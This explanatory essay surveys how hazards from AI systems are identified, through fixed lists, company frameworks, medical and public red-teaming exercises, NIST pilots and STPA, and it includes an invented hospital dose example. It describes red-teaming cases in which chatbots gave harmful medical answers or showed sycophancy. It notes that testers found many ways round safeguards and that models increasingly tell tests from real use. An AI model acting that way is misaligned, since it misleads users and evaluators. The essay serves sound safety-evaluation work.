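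A risk may also disappear from a list because the list's purpose has changed. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for policymakers, left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered. The new edition was limited to risks from the most advanced systems so that it would complement other work, including that of a UN panel, and not because the omitted risks had been found to be minor.

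The same term can refer to different hazards. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for effects on jobs and human autonomy, and they put help with biological weapons under "malicious use". Under the EU code, help with biological weapons is a systemic risk. Two analysts could therefore both report checking for systemic risks without having examined any of the same hazards. Saeri and colleagues found a similar problem with "red teaming", which refers to different activities by different people in different documents.

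### Four named risks and a search for others

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. One way to show compliance is to sign the code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A safety framework published by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines systemic risks as foreseeable risks of large-scale harm to people's health, safety or basic rights, to public security, or to society as a whole.

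The code's rule for identifying risks has two parts. First, every signatory has to search for systemic risks that its own model could pose. It compiles a list of possible risks to health, safety, security, rights and society, using what it knows about the model and about similar ones. It then considers where each risk could come from, for example from the model's capabilities or the way people will use it, and decides which risks are systemic. Secondly, the signatory has to treat four risks as systemic whatever its own search finds:

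- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The developer then writes scenarios for all the risks it has identified, including these four.

Suppose a company is about to release a model that millions of people will use as a companion. It has to assess the model's knowledge of biological weapons even if it considers the danger remote. None of the four listed risks clearly covers people becoming so attached to the model that their mental health suffers. The company should consider this under public health, and must also analyse it if it concludes that the harm could be large and widespread.

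This design combines a catalogue with a site-specific review, much as the fire procedure for nuclear plants does. The four named risks set a common minimum, and a regulator can easily check whether a developer has covered them. It is harder to check how well the developer searched for other systemic risks. If it reports none, the regulator has to judge whether there were none to find or the developer did not look very hard. Every risk the developer finds also makes more work for it, as it does for an applicant for a reactor licence. And since a risk has to be foreseeable to count as systemic, a developer that missed one could argue that it was unforeseeable.

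### What developers promise to look for

Stelling and colleagues tested how far companies' published frameworks commit them to such a search. Their evaluation, which first appeared in December 2025, covers the 12 companies that had published frameworks after promising to at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, mostly adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means that the framework does not mention the subject, 10% that it barely acknowledges it, and 100% that its commitment is nearly as strong as possible. One researcher first scored three of the evaluation's four parts, another scored the fourth, and two more checked all the scores.

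One criterion concerns open-ended red-teaming, in which testers search a model for kinds of danger that nobody specified in advance. The table shows the results for this and related criteria.

| What the framework commits the company to do | Highest score | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks (all criteria combined) | 32% (OpenAI) | Median of 16% |
| Search for unknown kinds of risk, such as by open-ended red-teaming | 10% | Nine of 12 companies scored 0% |
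| Look for new kinds of risk after release | 50% (Meta and Cohere) | Nine scored 10% or less |
| Add newly found risks to its analysis | 75% (Meta) | Ten scored 10% or less |

Stelling and colleagues criticise the frameworks for concentrating on categories specified in advance. Companies earned few points for open-ended searching, and those that earned any had only hinted at it. Amazon and G42, for example, indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks, but neither described a process for finding them. Meta had the best arrangements for adding new risks, but they apply only once a model can carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, which may be late.

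In an early version of its framework, OpenAI described its risk categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a team effort to find and add others. OpenAI had dropped that commitment by the time of the evaluation.

The scores measure public promises, not what companies do. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 research paper, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for work outside the frameworks because they could not tell whether it had continued. Companies may also have legal reasons to promise little. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a company that searches for new risks every month may prefer not to include that commitment in its framework. Even so, when a company scores 0%, outsiders have no public commitment to hold it to.

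The evaluators are not entirely independent. Most of the criteria come from a proposal led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the evaluation, and the evaluators' organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write its framework, though G42 still did not get a good score for open-ended searching. The evaluation is also out of date for Anthropic, which replaced its framework in February 2026.

The frameworks are weak on screening too. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they leave some risks out. Cohere says it excludes nuclear and radiological risks and AI systems that copy themselves because research on them is immature and often lacks a clear account of how harm would occur. This is a poor reason for dropping a hazard, because a lack of good studies leaves its size unknown. But stating the reason at least lets other people dispute it.

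### Checking a list against events

One way to measure a list's coverage is to sort real events into its categories and count those that do not fit. Two recent studies together do this, though for a list of remedies rather than hazards.

Saeri and colleagues, most of them at MIT, collected 831 measures for reducing AI risk from 13 documents and were able to sort 815 of them (98%) into 23 types. They had revised the types three times to accommodate measures that did not fit, so the 98% figure is not an independent test of the types.

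Popchanovska and colleagues then applied the same types to 9,705 news articles about AI incidents. They found responses to the incidents in 6,893 of the articles and attached 23,994 labels to those responses. Of these labels, 9,629 (40%) belonged to nine new types that the researchers had to add. The original list therefore covered 98% of the measures in the documents it was built from, but only 60% of the labels from news reports.

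The gap is partly a matter of definition. Experts who write about reducing risk mostly describe what an organisation should do in advance, while journalists report what happens afterwards, such as lawsuits, fines and bans. One of the new categories is "Avoidance & Denial", but denying a problem does little to reduce it. The count also depends on the language model that Popchanovska and colleagues used to extract the responses from the articles. Saeri and colleagues had tried language models for a similar task but went back to doing it by hand because the models sometimes invented, merged or left out measures.

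Even so, the comparison shows that testing a list against the documents used to write it can be misleading. Hazard lists could easily have the same problem, because their authors also draw heavily on earlier lists. A fair test would use incidents the authors had not seen.

Another way to find gaps is to test for hazards that a list omits. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and scored them on 809 measures of how AI affects its users. These conversations had several turns, unlike AILuminate's. The models did worst on learning and skills, where they avoided undesirable behaviour in only 16.3% of evaluations. AILuminate has no category for learning and skills, so a chatbot could earn "Excellent" while discouraging students from thinking for themselves. ImpactBench is also a fixed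 list. Its automatic judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Why testers still use fixed lists

AI safety tests use fixed lists of hazards mainly so that models can be compared. In insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025), Rebecca Weiss, the director of MLCommons, said companies had "no common, trusted means of comparing model risk". Kaiyom and colleagues had described the same problem the year before. Researchers had published 102 safety tests since 2018, but by March 2024 developers and others had used only 12 of them on the leading models. If one company reports on fraud and another on hate speech, a customer cannot tell which chatbot is safer, and each company can choose a test on which its own model does well.

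A shared list solves this problem, but the resulting ranking covers only the hazards on the list. In ImpactBench, the ranking of the ten models changed with the choice of test, the age of the simulated user and the weight given to each measure.

Fixed prompts also make a test repeatable. A developer can run them before and after changing a model to see whether it has become worse at refusing to help with fraud. Two groups of experts exploring the model freely would probably find different problems, as the two groups at the London clinic did, so a change in their findings might have little to do with the model. But a repeatable score can still fail to reflect how a model behaves in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed. Developers might also start training their chatbots to suit the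 current prompts, so the consortium keeps spare ones.

The third advantage is that once the consortium has paid for the prompts and the automatic judges, testing another chatbot takes little human work. If three people each spent a minute on every answer to AILuminate's official prompt set, grading one chatbot would take 600 hours.

This advantage shrinks for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking flights or managing a shop's stock, because each task needs its own test. In *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*, a plan from the same consortium, McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025) expect to need tests for thousands of tasks. To save effort, they would build a full test for a task only when simpler research tests suggest that some product is nearly ready for it. They would first check whether the agent can do the task and does nothing beyond it, and later how it handles confidential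 information, the user's control, unusual circumstances and attacks.

These questions work rather like the guide words in a HAZOP, since a tester can ask them about any agent without first listing the ways it might cause harm. The order saves money, but if an agent does badly on the early questions and a company uses it anyway, nobody may have tested how it responds to an attack. McGregor and colleagues would use the common tests to narrow a buyer's choice to a few products. They do not expect these tests to settle whether a product is safe for that buyer, who would then examine the risks specific to each one.

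## What a review of one particular AI system adds

A hospital that buys a chatbot to summarise patients' notes needs to know how often the underlying model leaves something out. It also needs to know who reads the summaries, which records the model can see, what other software acts on its output, what procedures staff follow, and which safeguards would catch a mistake. The hospital can't learn these last five things by sending prompts to the model and grading the answers.

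An AI system's surroundings can also change how well it works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that systems that behave safely in simple, controlled settings can often fail in unfamiliar and more complex ones. It adds that red-teaming is particularly difficult when several AI agents work together.

### Three small faults and a wrong dose

Here is an illustration with an invented hospital and invented numbers. An assistant built on a language model reads each new patient's file and writes a one-page summary, which a doctor checks and signs. One patient's kidneys have weakened, so an outside clinic has halved the dose of one of her drugs and sent the hospital a letter. Three things then go wrong:

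- Nobody has typed the change into the hospital's list of her drugs, which still shows the old dose.
- The assistant leaves the change out of its summary.
- The doctor is in a hurry and signs without opening the letter.

The patient gets twice the right dose. Any two of these faults would have done no harm without the third. If the list had been up to date, the doctor would have copied the right dose. If the summary had included the change, the doctor would have noticed that it contradicted the list. If the doctor had opened the letter, they would have found the new dose.

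Research on real systems shows why a hospital might tolerate the omissions. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues, which examined 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes and found an omission rate of 3.45%. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports that summaries of 100 emergency visits sometimes omitted relevant information, but that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. That average does not show how much harm an omission can do when the drug list is also wrong.

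Suppose the list is out of date for 5% of patients, the assistant omits 3% of dose changes, and doctors fail to check 20% of the time. If the faults are independent, three patients in 10,000 get a wrong dose. But a reviewer who visits the records office might learn that outside clinics send their letters as scans. Staff type in each change by hand, so the list falls behind. The assistant also reads scans badly, so the scanned letters cause both faults in the same patients.

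| Assumption | List out of date | Assistant omits the change | Doctor does not catch it | Wrong doses per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The faults are unrelated | 5% | 3% | 20% | 3 |
| Scanned letters cause the first two | 5% | 50% | 20% | 50 |
| Doctors also miss most errors | 5% | 50% | 70% | 175 |

The 70% in the last row comes from an experiment by Biro and colleagues, described in PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty family doctors saw 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the doctors did not deal with the errors adequately. The doctors were answering messages, not prescribing, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests a hospital should not count a signature as a strong safeguard.

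A test with clean, typed notes would give an omission rate of 3% whichever row was true. A review of the hospital could also show that the danger is smaller than it looks, for example because a pharmacist compares every dose with the patient's kidney tests. And it could suggest remedies that don't require changing the model, such as showing the date of each dose or warning the doctor about unread scans.

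The harm from an error also depends on what the next person does with the summary. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* describes how clinicians checked AI summaries of phone calls about moving heart attack patients between hospitals. Several times, a doctor on the phone said a drug was ready or under consideration, and the summary recorded it as given. If the receiving hospital relied on that summary, it might withhold a drug the patient had never received.

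### Clinicians as testers

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an event at which 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals tested three versions of ChatGPT with realistic medical requests. The researchers later ran the same prompts on a fourth version. Reviewers judged 20.1% of the 1,504 responses inappropriate, and about half of those contained factual errors. The participants were looking for weaknesses, so this figure is not an error rate for ordinary use. The models are also long out of date.

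The kinds of fault are more useful than the rate. One tester, playing a doctor, asked for a letter telling a patient that he had brain cancer, to be left in the lobby of the patient's workplace, and the chatbot wrote it. In another test, the chatbot stated that a patient had never been pregnant, although her notes mentioned a caesarean. Someone who had never worked with medical notes would be less likely to think of either test.

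*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop with 46 participants in 12 groups, each with at least one clinical expert. The groups had about two hours and a choice of four general-purpose models. They imitated well-meaning clinicians, whereas most red teams imitate people with bad intentions. Each group first asked one of its clinicians to describe their work, then considered where a chatbot might help.

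The groups found 32 prompts that led to potentially harmful answers. One participant uploaded the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and the chatbot described a significant improvement. Another asked a chatbot to act as a joint surgeon and advise an elderly woman with knee pain. The chatbot favoured a knee replacement, although her symptoms suggested sciatica or an inflamed bursa, which the operation would not help.

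The organisers sorted these faults into categories only after seeing them. One category was sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they seem to want to hear. AILuminate, by contrast, sets its categories in advance. For specialised advice, its judges check only for a suitable warning, so the X-ray and knee answers might both have passed if they had included one.

Neither event examined a system installed in a hospital. The clinicians knew how hospitals work, but they could not see how staff on a busy ward would use the answers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) similarly criticizes red-teaming in general because exercises stop as soon as harmful content appears, so they do not show whether or how people would act on it.

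*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a review of a system in daily use. Over two months in 2024, 31 doctors used an AI scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts the notes, for 7,545 notes. They checked 356 of the notes for four types of error and rated the harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. The researchers also measured how much of the text doctors had edited, which gives a hint of how carefully they were reading. But the sample is small for finding rare problems, since a fault that affects one note in 1,000 has only about a 30% chance of appearing in it.

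### Opening the review to the public

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers' own red teams are too narrow, partly because they favour the developer's categories of harm over those that users might name. The paper describes three exercises that Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, ran with public bodies in late 2024.

The first was part of a NIST pilot. Any adult living in the United States could join online, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser give false information, and a television guide reveal spoilers.

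The organisers recruited testers for the second from the 30 highest scorers in the first and brought them to CAMLIS, a security conference. Four companies or other owners supplied office software that used generative AI. The testers worked through six categories of risk and also assessed whether NIST's generative AI profile was a useful guide to testing. People who use a hazard list seldom get a formal chance to criticise it, so the testers' assessments would be valuable.

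The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that about 40 testers found 139 new ways to get round the systems' safeguards in two days. The government never released the results, reportedly for political reasons. One participant confirms in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the team wrote a report that never came out. Outsiders therefore cannot check how many of the 139 were serious, or whether any involved a hazard missing from NIST's profile.

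In the third exercise, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, testers looked for bias in nine countries and languages. The exercise produced data for new benchmarks, so the testers' findings can be added to a fixed list, much as fire panels' discoveries at nuclear plants were.

Kennedy and colleagues conclude that such exercises produce meaningful results and would work in most places that develop AI. But some of them work for Humane Intelligence, and they give no counts of what the testers found. Their paper is better evidence that a public exercise is feasible than that it finds hazards other methods miss.

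*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives some support for bringing in outsiders. It finds that the harms red teams miss are concentrated in languages other than English and in countries outside the West. It compares this with episodes in cryptography and medicine, such as the exclusion of women from drug trials, and argues that outside evaluators, rather than sharper versions of the existing tests, solved the problem in every case. A handful of episodes chosen for their similarity can't show how often outsiders are necessary. But more testing by a team that speaks only English will not find a fault that appears only in Tamil.

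### How safety engineers approach an AI system

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that assessors must state where people will use a general-purpose model before they can assess it properly. Similarly, aviation regulators certify a particular design of aircraft, not vehicles in general. The proposal dates from March 2023 and reappeared as a preprint in June 2026.

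Khlaaf borrows from self-driving cars the idea of an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly, such as motorways in clear weather. For an AI system, the analyst first chooses an application, such as healthcare. The analyst then lists the people involved, the parts of the system, protected characteristics such as race and age, and assets such as data and money, and asks what hazards could arise from combinations of these items.

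Three example entries show how varied the hazards can be. In one, a skin cancer detector misses tumours on darker skin because its training data included too few examples. In another, a calculation in a self-driving car's software produces an invalid number and the car accelerates out of control. In the third, workers who label training data suffer mental distress from reading hateful material. A good set of test images could reveal the first hazard, but no test of a finished model's answers would reveal the harm to the workers.

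The lists cover eight kinds of people, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset. That makes 1,064 combinations for one application, even before the analyst considers the parts of the system, and someone still has to decide which combinations deserve attention. Khlaaf reports no trial of the method, so its value in practice is unknown.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies an established method to the most advanced AI systems. The analysts asked STPA's four questions about each command, such as what would happen if a controller gave it at the wrong time. The command numbers go up to at least 24, which would make at least 96 questions. The analysts found more than one way each command could be unsafe.

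At this stage, the analysts deliberately ignored whether a safeguard already existed. This rule prevents the team from dismissing a hazard before examining it, but it also produces a long list with no indication of what matters most. The analysts examined four of the unsafe commands further as illustrations and did not claim that these were the most important.

In the invented hospital, the command would be the doctor's prescription. An analyst using STPA would ask why a competent doctor might write a wrong one. An obvious reason is false information about the current dose. The analyst would then trace that information and find that the drug list and the summary both depend on the same scanned letter.

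### Fixed prompts and human testers on the same applications

Nobody appears to have applied both a generic test and a specific review to the same AI system and counted the hazards each missed. The closest work is the NIST pilot described by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. Five organisations submitted seven applications, which went through up to three kinds of test: fixed prompts, red-teaming, and field testing, in which people use the application for an ordinary task.

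NIST (2025) gives example scores for three applications on a scale up to 10, where a higher score means more risk. The published scores are not quite comparable across the three kinds of test, because the testers' own opinions make up half of the red-team and field scores but none of the fixed-prompt score, and because trained annotators answered extra questions about the human conversations. The table therefore adds, in brackets, averages for the five annotator questions that all three kinds of test share.

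| Application | Fixed prompts | Red team | Field test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel adviser (5 fixed prompts) | 0.72 | 2.88 (3.04) | 2.36 (2.13) |
| Television guide (3 fixed prompts) | 2.29 | 3.55 (3.74) | 4.29 (2.88) |
| Meal planner (8 fixed prompts) | 6.30 | 3.39 (3.41) | 2.80 (2.84) |

On the shared questions, red-teaming gave the worst score for two applications, and fixed prompts gave the worst score for the third. A buyer who relied on the five travel prompts would have thought the travel adviser almost faultless. But the eight prompts for the meal planner made it look about twice as risky as the human testers did. Those prompts included requests for a barbecue menu that suited a nut allergy, then for meat "the more raw, the better", then for a menu for someone with coeliac disease. Whoever wrote them had evidently thought about how a meal planner could fail.

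That is also why the pilot cannot show whether generic lists or specific reviews are better. NIST wrote its fixed prompts for these particular tasks, so they were already partly specific. With so few prompts, one or two bad answers could change a score a lot. The scores are also averages, so if a red team found one new and very serious hazard among dozens of harmless conversations, its score would hardly change.

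The results show that different tests can give very different impressions of the same application, so a good result on one is a poor reason to skip the others. They do not show that a specific review finds more hazards. For that purpose, a more useful question is whether red-teamers produced harmful results outside the scenario they were given, which NIST asked them in a questionnaire. NIST also intends field tests to show whom an application helps or harms, and how often, which fixed prompts cannot show.

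### Why two reviews may disagree

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) notes that a red team's findings depend on its members, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools the model can use. Some researchers question whether red-teaming can produce repeatable results at all. The report also warns that finding no problems does not mean the risk is low, especially if the team had little time or limited access to the system.

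The medical workshop shows that the problems a review finds depend on who takes part. The participants preferred ChatGPT, so most of the problems they reported were in ChatGPT, and many branches of medicine had no representative there. For example, a group of cancer and liver specialists might never ask a question that a midwife would ask first.

Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as a failure. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) lists subjective judgements and disputed targets among red teaming's weaknesses. Annotators in NIST's pilot had trouble even with rules about matters as simple as revealing a plot. Before calibration, 111 of their 741 answers (15%) on whether an application had broken its rules were "unable to determine".

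Findings can also go out of date within weeks. Balazadeh and colleagues repeated the workshop's prompts two to four months later. The problem came back in 27 of 37 cases on the model that had originally given the harmful answer, and appeared in 62 of 103 cases on other models. Some developers may have changed their models, but a chatbot can also answer the same prompt differently from one day to the next, and a single repetition cannot distinguish between these explanations.

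An update can introduce faults as well as remove them. Of 376 prompts, Chang and colleagues found only 12 that led to inappropriate answers in every version of ChatGPT they tested. The oldest version answered another 81 acceptably, but at least one newer version did not. A hospital that carefully reviewed the oldest version would have missed those 81 problems.

Balazadeh and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks are inadequate and that review should be continuous. But their own evidence partly supports fixed prompts, because both teams discovered the changes by repeating the same prompts. It would be sensible for experts to look for faults first, then turn what they find into prompts that the hospital can run after every update. These would show whether old faults had returned, but someone would still have to look for new ones.

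The hospital could also keep the wrong dose on its list and record the pharmacist's check as the reason it is unlikely. This would follow the nuclear industry's rule for scenarios that are prevented only by a feature that could change.

The time a full review takes limits how often anyone can repeat it. The workshop took 92 hours of participants' time to find 32 prompts, or nearly three hours per prompt, not counting the organisers' work. Repeating it for every monthly update would take 1,104 hours of participants' time a year.

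### Language models that suggest hazards

Language models could reduce the work these reviews take by drafting the list of hazards. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) used them in an STPA of a system that itself contained language models. One of the commands in that system was a change that data scientists make to its models. The paper found language models effective at working through a checklist of ways each command could go wrong. Practitioners would then review the results.

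The quality of the suggestions probably depends on how much information about the system the model receives. In an earlier approach, engineers gave it one command at a time. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes a tool that gives the model a diagram of the whole system, the losses and hazards already identified, and its own previous suggestions, to make repetition less likely. In the hospital, a model given only the command "prescribe the drug" can suggest that the dose might be wrong. If it is also told that the list and the summary depend on the same letter, it might suggest the letter as a common cause. It is less likely to do so if the diagram omits the scanned letters.

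A tool can work through a checklist thoroughly without adding anything new. To find out whether language models extend experts' lists or repeat familiar items, researchers would need to have experts write a list on their own, then count how many of a model's additions the experts accepted as real and important. Nobody appears to have published such a count for an AI system. These two tools also date from early 2025, and current models are much more capable.

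There are reasons to expect either result. Models learn from published accident reports and hazard analyses, so they may mostly suggest what is already in the literature. Two models that learned from the same documents may also agree because they share a source, as two teams with the same catalogue may. But no engineer has read more than a fraction of that literature, and a model may suggest a hazard that is familiar in chemical works but new to a hospital.

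A tool that helps with safety analysis can also introduce hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool, including the language model, the automatic checks on its output and the engineer on call. The hazards it identifies include a report emailed with errors still unresolved and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. Analysts usually leave their own tools outside the system they are studying. They would probably find such hazards if they included those tools, although the paper describes these as hazards that classical STPA never raises.

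Experts who start from a model's draft may also find it hard to disagree with that draft. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The effect may be smaller for a draft list of hazards, which is more likely to mislead by leaving something out than by giving a wrong answer. A safety team can easily avoid the problem by writing its own list before it looks at the model's.
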